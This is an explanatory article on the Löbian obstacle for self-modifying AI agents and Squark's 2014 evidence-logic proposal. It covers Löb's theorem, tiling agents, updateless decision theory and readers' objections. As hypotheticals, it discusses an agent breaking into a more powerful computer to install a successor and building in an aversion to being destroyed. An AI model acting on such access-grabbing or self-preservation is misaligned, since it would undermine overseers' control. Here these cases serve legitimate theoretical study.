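# Squark's evidence logic and the Löbian obstacle

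## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot trust its successor

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of artificial agents that can rewrite their own code. An agent that acts only when it has a formal proof that the action is good cannot approve, on general grounds, a successor that uses the same proof system. The obstacle is named after Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Squark (2014) proposed a way around it in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Under this proposal, the agent would weigh evidence for and against a sentence instead of demanding a proof.

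### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, the successor operation "+1", addition and multiplication. It also has an induction scheme, under which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. The language of PA covers only numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that numbers are enough to express facts about proofs. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x" is a relation between two numbers. "s is provable in PA" is then the arithmetical statement that some number p stands in that relation to the code of s. Prov(s) denotes this statement.

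Everything that PA proves is true of the natural numbers. Logicians call this property soundness; consistency, which is weaker, means only that a theory proves no contradiction. Squark points out that PA has no single sentence expressing its own soundness, "for all s, if s is provable, then s". Such a sentence would need a formula meaning "the sentence with code s is true", and from that formula one could build the liar's sentence, "this sentence is false". PA does have a separate sentence Prov(s) → s for each s, but by Löb's theorem it proves that sentence only if it also proves s.

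The theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952: what can one say about a sentence that asserts its own provability? Martin Löb's reply covered a good deal more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, he showed that PA proves Prov(s) → s only in the trivial case where PA already proves s. His proof rests on three properties of Prov, now called the derivability conditions:

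- If PA proves A, then PA proves Prov(A).
- PA proves Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
- PA proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies, for any property that arithmetic can express, a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Now assume that PA proves Prov(A) → A. The lemma gives a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (Prov(B) → A). The following are then all theorems of PA:

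1. Prov(B) → (Prov(Prov(B)) → Prov(A)), from the definition of B by the first condition and two uses of the second.
2. Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B)), by the third condition.
3. Prov(B) → Prov(A), from lines 1 and 2.
4. Prov(B) → A, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. B, because line 4 is what B is equivalent to.
6. Prov(B), from line 5 by the first condition.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 4. Without it, the argument in PA gets no further than "if B is provable, so is A".

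Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When A is "0 = 1", the instance Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which is the consistency of PA. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, as the same encyclopedia's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states. A related consequence that matters for agents is that PA cannot prove that no proof of s exists, even after refuting s. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that the theorem holds for every predicate that meets the derivability conditions, so changing the definition of "provable" does not help.

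### Acting only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to artificial intelligence in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves building a successor with the same goals and a similar decision rule. The successor will in turn approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

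Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, restates the rule that an agent with proof system S takes an action a only if it has found a proof in S of a → G. Here "a" stands for "the agent takes action a" and G for "the goal is achieved". Both are sentences of arithmetic. The agent is a computer program that returns its chosen action, and "a" means that this program halts with output a. In Fallenstein's toy case, the agent can return 0 or 1, and its goal is to return 1. The program must refer to its own source code to state what it is trying to prove, and it can do so with a standard programming trick called quining.

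Yudkowsky (2013) gave the reason for demanding proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his June announcement of the paper. A self-improving system may rewrite itself very many times, so he argued that the total probability of catastrophe should not include an independent contribution from each rewrite. A risk of one in a thousand at each of a thousand rewrites leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all. Testing a new version on sample problems leaves this kind of risk, whereas a proof does not, provided its axioms are true. The inside of a computer chip is deterministic enough for proofs about it to be realistic.

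Readers of the announcement doubted that any of this would matter in practice. One commenter argued that so many models of a future AI are possible that work on a single one has a tiny chance of being relevant, and offered the Chinese economy as an equally good model of a self-improving system. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He argued by analogy that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited power. The analogy justifies studying the simple case but does not establish that a realistic system will have the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky allowed that nobody can be certain of that.

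### Lucy, Lucy2 and Kurt

Squark illustrates the problem with a self-modifying agent called Lucy, which looks for formal proofs that an action will increase expected utility. If the goal G is "expected utility increases", Lucy follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule. One action Lucy can take is to turn itself into a new agent, Lucy2, which uses the same theory T. Lucy would like to reason as follows.

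1. Lucy2 takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of a → G. (Lucy can verify this by inspecting Lucy2's code.)
2. Suppose that Lucy2 takes a. Then a proof exists, that is, Prov(a → G).
3. Therefore a → G.
4. Lucy2 does take a, by supposition, so G.
5. The argument works for any a, so whatever Lucy2 does achieves the goal.

Only line 3 is a problem. To derive it from line 2, Lucy's theory T must prove Prov(a → G) → (a → G), meaning that if a → G is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves a → G. Lucy can therefore rely on Lucy2's judgement about exactly the actions that Lucy could have approved without it. For an action that would miss the goal, Lucy cannot even prove that Lucy2 will never find a proof recommending it, because proving that any sentence is unprovable in T would also prove that T is consistent.

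Despite the theorem, Lucy can still prove other things about Lucy2, for instance that its motors move only after its proof checker has accepted a proof. Lucy could also work through particular situations one at a time. But Lucy2 is supposed to be at least as clever as Lucy, preferably cleverer, so Lucy generally can't foresee what it will do. Lucy therefore has to reason about all of Lucy2's actions at once, with a "for every a" statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and it makes line 3 hard to avoid.

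In Squark's second example, which involves no self-modification, Lucy observes another agent, Kurt, and infers that Kurt proves theorems in the same formal system as Lucy. Lucy then learns that Kurt has proved some theorem s, but not how. A human mathematician in this position would accept s with as much confidence as they had in their observations of Kurt. Lucy can conclude that s is provable, written Prov(s), but cannot infer s from this and would have to find a proof itself.

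Kurt matters because giving Lucy a special, laxer standard for judging its own modifications would not solve the problem in Kurt's case. In the discussion under the post, Squark adds a harder case in which Lucy, instead of modifying itself, considers breaking into a much more powerful computer and programming it to be Lucy2. The result is the same as a self-modification, but the programmers are unlikely to have written a definition of self-modification that covers it, so Lucy would have to apply its ordinary standard of proof. Squark wants an agent that reasons about itself and its descendants as it does about everything else in the world.

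### Climbing up and climbing down

Squark considers adding the missing step from "s is provable" to s as a new inference rule, which allows one to write down s after proving Prov(s). Call PA with this rule PA1. Someone who has proved in PA that a proof of s exists can then derive s in PA1. But "s is provable in PA1" is a new arithmetical statement, and PA1 has no rule for getting from it to s. Adding that rule gives PA2, which lacks the rule for "s is provable in PA2". Adding infinitely many rules at once produces a theory PAω with the same defect, and the series continues through the infinite ordinals, the numbers with which mathematicians count past infinity, without ever reaching a theory that contains the rule for its own proofs.

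If Squark's addition is a rule that applies only to theorems, it lets PA prove nothing new. PA is sound, so whenever it proves that a proof of s exists, one does exist, and PA could already prove s. The rule would not help Lucy either, because she has not proved Prov(a → G) outright. It appears in line 2 only under a supposition about what Lucy2 does. Lucy needs the implication Prov(s) → s as an axiom.

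Adding the implications creates stronger theories. Let T+1 be T together with the axioms "if T proves s, then s", including those for statements about an arbitrary number n. T+1 proves that T is consistent, which T cannot do. T+2 extends T+1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+1 can carry out the five-line argument for a successor that reasons in T. This avoids the obstacle, but every successor must use a weaker theory than its parent.

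An agent that starts with T+10 can have ten generations of approved successors, and the last of them can approve no further agent of its own kind. There is still a limit if the agent starts at an infinite level. An agent with T+ω, which includes every finite level, must pick some finite n for its successor, which can then have only n further generations of approved successors. The same problem arises at any higher starting level, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

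The descent also reduces mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player chops heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut, and the player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights together. PA+1 proves it for all heights because it can use the fact that PA has a proof for each one. If a parent gives its successor PA in place of PA+1, the successor can't prove theorems of this sort, even though the programme aims at self-improvement.

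Another idea fails in the opposite direction, by letting the agent accept every action. The agent accepts an action a if it can prove a condition C(a), defined to mean "a → G, or else C(a) is provable". This definition is meant to allow proofs that a proof exists, to any depth. But it makes Prov(C(a)) → C(a) trivially provable, so by Löb's theorem C(a) is provable for every a. C(a) is in effect one of Henkin's sentences that assert their own provability, all of which are theorems.

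### The remedies of 2013 and their limits

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that keep the theories in the chain from falling below a fixed level of strength. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories T0, T1, T2, .... Each theory contains PA and has as axioms that the next theory's theorems are true, so a parent that uses T0 can approve a successor that uses T1. In its plain form, however, this construction fails. Raising every index by one turns any proof in T0 into a proof in T1, and T0 can prove this. T0 therefore proves its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

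The repair is to make the axioms of Tn apply only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. For each particular n, PA can prove that this condition holds. It cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent, so T0 can no longer shift all of its proofs upwards. The resulting theories are consistent if ZF is. However, T0 proves that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that some n violates the condition, which means that an agent built on this theory believes ZF is inconsistent.

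The second construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids the false belief. It adds to PA a constant κ, which the theory specifies only as a natural number. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, and both agents use the same theory.

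A short induction shows that the axioms are consistent and that κ can be arbitrarily large. The axioms hold vacuously when κ = 0. If they hold when κ = n, then everything the theory proves is true at κ = n, which is what the axioms require when κ = n + 1. It is much less clear what κ would mean to an agent that actually reasoned this way, and the paper does not propose either construction as a design for a real mind.

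Both remedies are for agents that prove things and pursue a goal they either achieve or miss. Fallenstein describes a further problem with extending the rule to agents that maximise utility. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10, and compares them by proving what utility each choice would bring. If it takes the $5, then "the agent takes the $10" is false, and any implication that starts from it is true, including "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1". The programmer Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent with a sound proof system that finds such a proof and takes the $5 because of it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule avoids this problem because it considers only the action actually taken, but it accepts any action that is good enough. In his announcement, Yudkowsky lists that standard as too weak for agents with limited computing power, and maximising as impossible for them.

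The paper extends its formalism to probabilities only in what its abstract calls a "very crude" way. Probability is harder to handle because, unlike proof, it is not monotonic. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so a parent can check it without knowing anything else. But new evidence can sharply lower a high probability, and an estimate that looks sound on its own can mislead because of what it leaves out. Paul Christiano and others had by then shown that a theory can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but nobody had used that result to build a decision rule for agents.

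*Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason probabilistically. This gave some reason for optimism, but Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve their successors. Squark set out to show this in March 2014.

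## The March 2014 proposal: probabilities from weighted evidence

Squark built evidence logic on a formula by Slepnev, whose LessWrong username is cousin_it. The formula gives probabilities to sentences in an inconsistent theory T. Ordinary logic is no help there, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and also its negation. Suppose that each proof has a code made of bits, that no code is the beginning of another, and that a fair coin decides each bit. A particular proof of l bits then comes up with probability 2^(−l). The formula is:

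P(s) = (probability of getting a proof of s) / (probability of getting a proof of s or of not-s)

Each extra bit of length halves a proof's weight, so the side with the shorter proofs tends to win. Squark compares this to a courtroom, where both sides may present arguments. The weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

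### Why a decision theory needed the formula

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 for situations where the environment depends on what an agent's algorithm would decide, for instance because someone has predicted the decision. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every possible observation. For each policy, the agent assumes that its algorithm follows that policy and calculates the expected utility. It then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. If the algorithm is deterministic, the assumption is false for every policy but one. Adding to PA a false statement about a program's output makes the theory inconsistent, so UDT has to get sensible answers out of inconsistent theories.

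Proof search goes wrong even in a simple choice between $5 and $10. Benson-Tilsen traces the mistake to Löb's theorem in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, it also proves the spurious implication "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 0". An agent that finds this implication before the correct one takes the $5, and an agent that knows its own search order can carry out this reasoning in PA. PA therefore proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5", and by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes the $5.

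Vladimir Nesov found a patch, which Slepnev published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof. Benson-Tilsen showed that for one simple class of agents, this is in effect the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. But the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and the patch does not extend easily to probabilities.

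Another approach used proof length. A sensible proof that taking the $10 brings utility 10 needs only the code of the environment. A spurious proof is usually longer because it has to simulate the agent to show that the agent does not take the $10. Slepnev worked on this idea with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in September 2013 and described it in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. Giving each implication a probability according to its own proof length would not work, because in a complicated problem all the relevant proofs are long. Slepnev instead compared implications that give different utilities for the same action and set each one's probability to its share of their total weight. Squark most likely had this post in mind, though Squark's version compares a sentence with its negation instead of comparing rival utilities.

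The workshop participants had a second reason to care about inconsistent theories, which Slepnev had raised in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. An AI must write a program that will face a bet on the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, someone asks the program for $100. If it is odd, the program receives $10,000, but only if it would have paid in the even case. The AI can't compute the digit, so it should want a program that pays. But the program can compute the digit, and if it is even, paying looks like a loss of $100. Slepnev proposed that the AI give the program a fixed set of weighted theories, such as PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but the program must still reason with it.

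Squark meant evidence logic to be a component of UDT and thought of Lucy as a UDT agent. In an inconsistent theory, a sentence with short evidence for it and long evidence against it should therefore get a high probability.

Later work casts doubt on proof length as a guide to what would have happened. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an environment where action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. Suppose it takes action 1. Then PA proves that it does and that the payment is 10, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payment is 0. PA therefore has a short proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", although PA is consistent and action 1 would intuitively have paid 10. *Proof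 Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* modified the conjecture, but an update to that post reports that the new version fails too. These examples count against using evidence logic inside UDT, but they leave open whether it could help Lucy trust Lucy2.

### The definition

Cousin_it's formula does not help with the Löbian obstacle because it counts only proofs of s and of not-s, so a proof that s is very probable does not change the result. The formula also gives 0/0 for a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Squark extends the formula by counting evidence about the probability of s as evidence about s, and by assigning an interval of probabilities instead of a single number.

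A piece of evidence is a text v of l(v) bits. It has a sign (positive or negative), a strength between 0 and 1, and an energy, which is a penalty that depends on a candidate probability q. There are six kinds of evidence for or against s. In the table, t is the strength of v as evidence about the sentence in quotation marks.

| The text v is | Sign | Strength for s | Energy at q |
|---|---|---|---|
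| a proof of s | + | 1 | (1 − q)² |
| a proof of not-s | − | 1 | q² |
| positive evidence for "P_min(s) ≥ p", or negative evidence for "P_min(s) < p" | + | t × p | t(q − p)² if q < p, otherwise 0 |
| positive evidence for "P_max(s) ≤ p", or negative evidence for "P_max(s) > p" | − | t × (1 − p) | t(q − p)² if q > p, otherwise 0 |

The total energy of q is the sum, over all evidence v about s, of 2^(−l(v)) times the energy of v. Each energy is a continuous convex function of q, so its graph is bowl-shaped, perhaps with a flat bottom. The total is also continuous and convex, so the values of q that minimize it form a closed interval from P_min(s) to P_max(s).

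The post's energy formulas for the two kinds of evidence about P_max appear to have the wrong subscript. They use the strength of v as evidence for "P_min(s) ≥ p", although v is evidence about P_max(s). The strengths listed beside the formulas have the right subscripts, so this is probably a copying error, and the factor should be t, as in the last row of the table.

The sign and strength of a text for s do not affect the interval of s itself, but they matter when s is a statement about the probability of another sentence, because the strength then becomes the factor t one level down. Evidence about evidence gets weaker with every layer, because each step multiplies by p or 1 − p.

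P_min depends on evidence about sentences that mention P_min, but this does not make the definition circular, because these sentences appear in it only as strings of symbols, and Gödel's diagonal lemma allows a formula to refer to its own code. Squark also counts a proof of any sentence equivalent to s in propositional logic, such as not-not-s, as a proof of s. Squark hoped this would make the intervals of related sentences fit together as probabilities should, but gave up that hope two weeks later.

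### Two sentences and their intervals

Suppose that the only evidence about s is a 10-bit proof of s and a 12-bit proof of not-s. The total energy is

2^(−10) × (1 − q)² + 2^(−12) × q².

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that 4(1 − q) = q, so the interval is the single point q = 0.8. Cousin_it's formula gives the same answer, 2^(−10) / (2^(−10) + 2^(−12)) = 4/5. The two methods agree whenever all the evidence consists of proofs, because the weighted average minimises a weighted sum of squared distances. The average here counts each proof of s as one and each proof of not-s as zero. The energy at 0.8 is above zero because no value of q satisfies both proofs. Squark believed that in a consistent theory the minimum energy is always zero.

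Suppose the only evidence is a proof of "P_min(s) ≥ 0.9". Its energy is (q − 0.9)² for q below 0.9 and zero for q at or above 0.9, so the interval is [0.9, 1]. The proof's length makes no difference because there is no other evidence to weigh it against. Adding a proof of not-s of the same length moves the result to the single point q = 0.45, halfway between 0 and 0.9. Proofs of s and not-s of equal length would have given 0.5, so indirect evidence at 0.9 counts for almost as much as a proof of s.

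A sentence with no evidence has zero energy everywhere, so it gets the whole interval [0, 1]. Squark describes the interval as a kind of "Knightian uncertainty", the economists' term for uncertainty that has no definite probability. Lucy would need single numbers to compute an expected utility. Squark could only speculate about how to get a single number from an interval in general, but expected P_min and P_max to coincide in many interesting cases.

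The full definition is not a practical algorithm because no program can examine infinitely many texts. Squark pointed out that ignoring all evidence longer than some limit D makes an approximation computable in time exponential in D. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and each further bit doubles the number. With this limit, a statement about a distant digit of pi gets [0, 1] if the shortest proof about that digit is longer than D and there is no shorter indirect evidence, even though the statement can be settled by arithmetic.

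### Lucy's new argument

Let s(a) be the sentence "action a increases expected utility". Squark wants Lucy to reason about Lucy2 as follows.

1. Lucy2 uses the same evidence logic as Lucy.
2. If Lucy2 takes an action a, it has strong evidence for s(a).
3. Therefore s(a) has a high probability in the logic they share.
4. Evidence that a sentence has a high probability is evidence for the sentence.
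5. Therefore Lucy has evidence that expected utility will increase.

Line 4 replaces "if s is provable, then s", a step that a proof-based agent cannot use because of Löb's theorem. Line 4 holds by definition, since the third row of the table turns evidence for "P_min(s) ≥ p" into evidence for s.

Line 3 does not follow from line 2 as it stands, because stronger evidence on the other side could outweigh the evidence for s(a). A stricter decision rule would fix this. Lucy2 could act only after establishing that P_min(s(a)) is at least 0.9. Checking short texts can be enough for this if the encoding gives long texts a small total weight. Suppose that Lucy2 has a 10-bit proof of s(a) and finds no contrary evidence up to length D. If all longer texts together weigh at most a ninth of 2^(−10), then P_min(s(a)) is at least 0.9 even if every one of them turns out to be a proof of not-s(a). Lucy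 can read this rule in Lucy2's code and prove:

(A) For every a, if Lucy2 takes a, then P_min(s(a)) ≥ 0.9.

For a single known sentence, the rest of the argument works. Suppose Kurt also reasons by evidence, and Lucy establishes that his evidence puts P_min(s) at 0.9 or more. With no other evidence, her own interval for s becomes [0.9, 1], and she doesn't have to rediscover Kurt's evidence. If Lucy reasoned by proof and knew only that s was provable, she could not have moved towards accepting s at all.

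But trusting Lucy2 requires more than this. Lucy needs a high P_min for one general sentence:

(B) For every a, if Lucy2 takes a, then s(a).

Under the definition, evidence about (B) is a proof of (B), a proof of its negation, or evidence about P_min or P_max of (B) itself. Statement (A) is none of these. It concerns the probabilities of many separate sentences, one for each action, and the definition has no rule for deriving the probability of (B) from those probabilities.

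Part of the difficulty is that (A) is conditional. It gives Lucy evidence for a particular s(a) only if Lucy can also prove that Lucy2 will take a, which Lucy generally cannot do. The rule for evidence applies only to what Lucy has proved, not to assumptions. The extra inference rule that Squark considered for PA had the same limitation.

The other part is the step from each action being good to all of them being good. If Lucy2 takes ten actions, each independently with a 0.9 chance of being good, the chance that all ten are good is only about 0.35. Even a correct rule for combining the probabilities would therefore have to allow for a drop in probability, and (B) covers every action Lucy2 might ever take.

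Lucy could try to avoid the "for every a" by considering the single sentence "the action that Lucy2 takes is good". If Lucy2 takes a, a record of its program running proves this, so the theory proves that the single sentence is equivalent to s(a). But evidence logic guarantees equal intervals only for sentences that are equivalent in propositional logic. A proof of the new sentence may have to include the whole record of the run, and every extra bit halves the proof's weight. Lucy would need a general theorem limiting how far the two probabilities can differ, and Squark does not provide one. Squark called the analysis "very sketchy" and said only that it gave hope of the desired result.

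### The danger in the missing rule

For provability, a rule for the missing step would infer a general sentence from "every instance of this sentence is provable". A theory that can apply this rule to its own proofs is inconsistent. To see why, take any sentence s and let φ(n) be the statement "either n is not the code of a proof of s, or s holds".

1. If a particular number n does not code a proof of s, the theory can prove this by checking, so it proves φ(n).
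2. If n does code a proof of s, then the theory proves s, and so it proves φ(n).
3. Every instance of φ is therefore provable, and the theory can itself prove that this is so.
4. By the new rule, the theory proves "for every n, φ(n)".
5. This says that if any number codes a proof of s, then s, or in other words Prov(s) → s.

By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves s. Since s could be any sentence, the theory proves every sentence. Adding the rule only for proofs in the old theory T avoids the contradiction, but the resulting theory is at least as strong as T+1, so Lucy would be back to a descending sequence of theories.

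This does not settle the probabilistic case. Suppose a new rule gave every sentence of the form Prov(s) → s a probability of 0.99. Löb's theorem would not apply, because it requires a proof of that sentence, not just a high probability. A theory could well assign a high probability to its own consistency without being able to prove it. But a workable rule would also have to cover instances that are merely probable, and would need an argument that it creates no new paradox about P_min.

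While working on a different system, Squark had already guessed, in the comments under *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), that if each instance of a general sentence is provable, the probability of the general sentence should approach 1 as computing resources grow. Squark had no proof. A reader replied with a result by Will Sawin about probabilities that converge in this way. If they approach 1 for every true sentence of the form "for all n, P(n)", where a computation can check each P(n), then they approach 0 for some true sentences of the more complex form "for every m there is an n such that ...". Sawin's result concerns single probabilities, so it does not apply directly to Squark's intervals.

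## Readers' objections and the revision of late March 2014

### Strong evidence of strong evidence

Lucy's new argument treats evidence that a sentence is probable as evidence for the sentence itself. The commenter ThisSpaceAvailable asked whether this assumes that strong evidence of strong evidence of X is strong evidence of X, which they thought was false. Squark replied that strengths multiply with each layer. The definition does multiply strengths this way, but this makes a difference only when there is opposing evidence.

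Let r be the sentence "P_min(s) ≥ 0.9", and suppose that the only evidence is a proof of "P_min(r) ≥ 0.01". This supports r very weakly, giving it the interval [0.01, 1]. The proof counts as evidence for r with strength 0.01, so its energy for s is 0.01 × (q − 0.9)² for q < 0.9 and zero for q ≥ 0.9. The factor 0.01 flattens the curve but does not move its lowest points, so the interval for s is still [0.9, 1], even though the lower bound on r is only 0.01.

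Now add a proof of not-s of the same length. The total energy is proportional to 0.01 × (q − 0.9)² + q², which is lowest at q = 0.009/1.01, or about 0.009. Here the multiplication matters a great deal, as a comparison with other kinds of evidence shows:

| Evidence for s | Interval if unopposed | Result against an equally long proof of not-s |
|---|---|---|
| a proof of s | 1 | 0.5 |
| a proof of "P_min(s) ≥ 0.9" | [0.9, 1] | 0.45 |
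| a proof of "P_min(r) ≥ 0.9" | [0.9, 1] | 0.43 |
| a proof of "P_min(r) ≥ 0.01" | [0.9, 1] | 0.009 |

A strength of 0.01 thus reduces a text's influence about as much as seven extra bits of length would, and neither has any effect if nothing opposes the text. In ordinary probability theory, the product is a lower bound. If r has probability 0.01, and s has probability 0.9 when r is true, then s has a probability of at least 0.009, and nothing stronger follows. Evidence logic uses the product as a weight, but it should use it to limit how far the evidence can push s. Replacing the target p in the energy formula with t × p would correct this example and leave the one-layer case unchanged, because a proof has t = 1.

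Philosophers were having a similar argument about people. In a 2007 essay on religious disagreement, Richard Feldman coined the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence." He thought that if a theist and an atheist each have a private insight and know about the other's, neither can disregard the other's insight just because it occurred to someone else.

A counterexample came from *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011). Someone draws a card from a standard deck and shows it to John. You learn only that the card is black. This doubles the chance that John has seen the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and seeing it would give him conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the chance of an ace stays at 1/13, because learning the colour doubles the chance of each black ace and rules out the two red ones. Under Squark's rule, anything that supports "P_min(s)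 ≥ p" counts in favour of s, with no check for whether it also counts against s in another way.

The slogan does hold under a condition that Roche describes in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*. If X raises the probability of Y, and Y raises the probability of Z, then X raises the probability of Z, provided that X does not make Z less likely once you know whether Y is true. In Roche's example, a trusted colleague believes that a meeting is today, although an email gave the date as tomorrow. You don't know why the colleague believes this, but you should still become more confident that the meeting is today. Lucy is in much the same position when it learns that Kurt's evidence favours s.

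Roche notes, however, that X can meet the condition and raise the probability of Z without making it high. If Y has a probability of 0.9 given X, Z has a probability of 0.9 given Y, and Z never happens without Y, then Z has a probability of only 0.81 given X. ThisSpaceAvailable asked about strong evidence, so the objection was right on this point.

On Feldman's later, weaker version of the principle, anyone with evidence that somebody has evidence for p also has *some* evidence for p. Comesaña and Tal show in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* that this is trivially true. Any evidence E entails "E or p", which supports p, so everyone has some evidence for nearly everything. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* they proposed a better principle, to which McCutcheon offered a counterexample in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*. None of these principles would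 give Lucy a number to act on.

### Can a theory prove that a sentence has probability 1?

A reader called Manfred would have preferred to start from the properties that the probabilities should have. Manfred also feared a clash with Löb's theorem if the theory ever proved "P_min(s) ≥ 1". Squark asked how anyone could violate a theorem. In fact, a consistent theory T cannot prove "P_min(s) ≥ 1" for any sentence s, even "0 = 0":

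1. A proof of not-s adds a term w × q² to the total energy of s, with w greater than 0. At q = 1 this term is rising.
2. No other term is falling at q = 1. The term for a proof of s, a multiple of (1 − q)², is flat there, and so are the terms for all other positive evidence.
3. The total energy is therefore lower just below 1 than at 1, so P_min(s) is less than 1. This is elementary enough for T to prove "if not-s is provable, then P_min(s) < 1".
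4. If T also proved "P_min(s) ≥ 1", it would prove that not-s is unprovable.
5. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T is then inconsistent.

The argument does not extend to thresholds below 1, because checking short texts can be enough to prove "P_min(s) ≥ 0.99". Lucy2's decision rule must therefore use a threshold below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99.

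Manfred then restated the worry that adding the axiom "if P_min(s) = 1, then s" would cause trouble. Squark answered that the usual notion of consistency does not apply to a system that also works for inconsistent theories. But Manfred had asked about consistent axioms, and for these the worry is justified. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "P_min(L) < 1". The axiom for L amounts to "if L is false, then L", so the enlarged theory proves L. Squark held that theorems of a consistent theory get probability 1. If so, P_min(L) is 1 and L is false, which means the enlarged theory may be consistent but proves a false sentence.

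Lucy's argument does not need this axiom, because the argument goes from a high probability to evidence and never to the bare sentence. Manfred attributed the axiom to the post and called it "GL". The current post has no axiom of that name, so Squark may have edited it.

Manfred also doubted that a decision theory needs to reason in inconsistent theories. Timeless decision theory, an older proposal by Yudkowsky, represents the agent's computation as a node in a causal diagram. To find what would happen if the agent took the $10, one cuts the node's incoming links and sets its output directly, without assuming anything false. Squark replied that most people had abandoned that theory for UDT, and that there was no well-defined recipe for drawing such a diagram. If someone found one, evidence logic would lose one of its two purposes but could still serve the other, trust.

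### Why Lucy cannot assume that it is sane

A reader called V_V thought that self-modification was irrelevant, because the obstacle arises even if Lucy2 is an exact copy of Lucy. V_V took the obstacle to be the old question "how can I know that I'm not insane?", which nobody can answer. Humans assume that they are sane and get along well enough. V_V suggested that Lucy could likewise assume that it takes only good actions, and use this to prove things about Lucy2.

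Squark replied that Lucy does not need to prove its sanity to act. It finds a proof that an action is good and then acts. The question of its sanity comes up only when Lucy has to reason about an agent like itself, where Löb's theorem prevents a formal theory from assuming its own soundness.

V_V's suggestion concerns Lucy's actions rather than its proofs, and it fails for a simpler reason. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule, Lucy may take an action a once it has proved a → G. With the axiom "whatever Lucy does achieves the goal", Lucy can prove this immediately for every a, including disastrous ones. The assumption might be true of a Lucy that never used it, because that Lucy would need some other proof of a → G before acting, but adopting it as an axiom removes that requirement.

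Squark conceded that the problem arises even without self-modification. Suppose someone drops an anvil on Lucy. Lucy cannot justify dodging by the good it would do if it survived, because that would require trusting its future self. The programmers could build in an aversion to being destroyed, but Squark thought this "seems like a hack".

V_V answered that the argument now proved too much, because an agent that can't trust its future selves to follow through on a plan could never plan at all. Squark suggested that Lucy could take an action if it is the first in a sequence that Lucy can prove to be good. Lucy would then dodge an anvil that threatened a plan already under way, but still could not dodge for the general reason that the world is better with Lucy in it. The suggestion also assumes that the later Lucy will carry out the rest of the sequence, which is easy to prove for a machine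 that follows a fixed list but much harder for one that keeps reconsidering.

A weaker standard for self-modification would have avoided some of this, but Squark wanted Lucy to use the same standard for itself as for everything else. A special category for "agents" would cover Kurt too, but Squark expected it to be hard to define. Squark suspected that human brains use something like evidence logic, since arguments for and against come more naturally to people than proofs do. That would explain how humans can trust themselves, but Squark offered no evidence for the idea.

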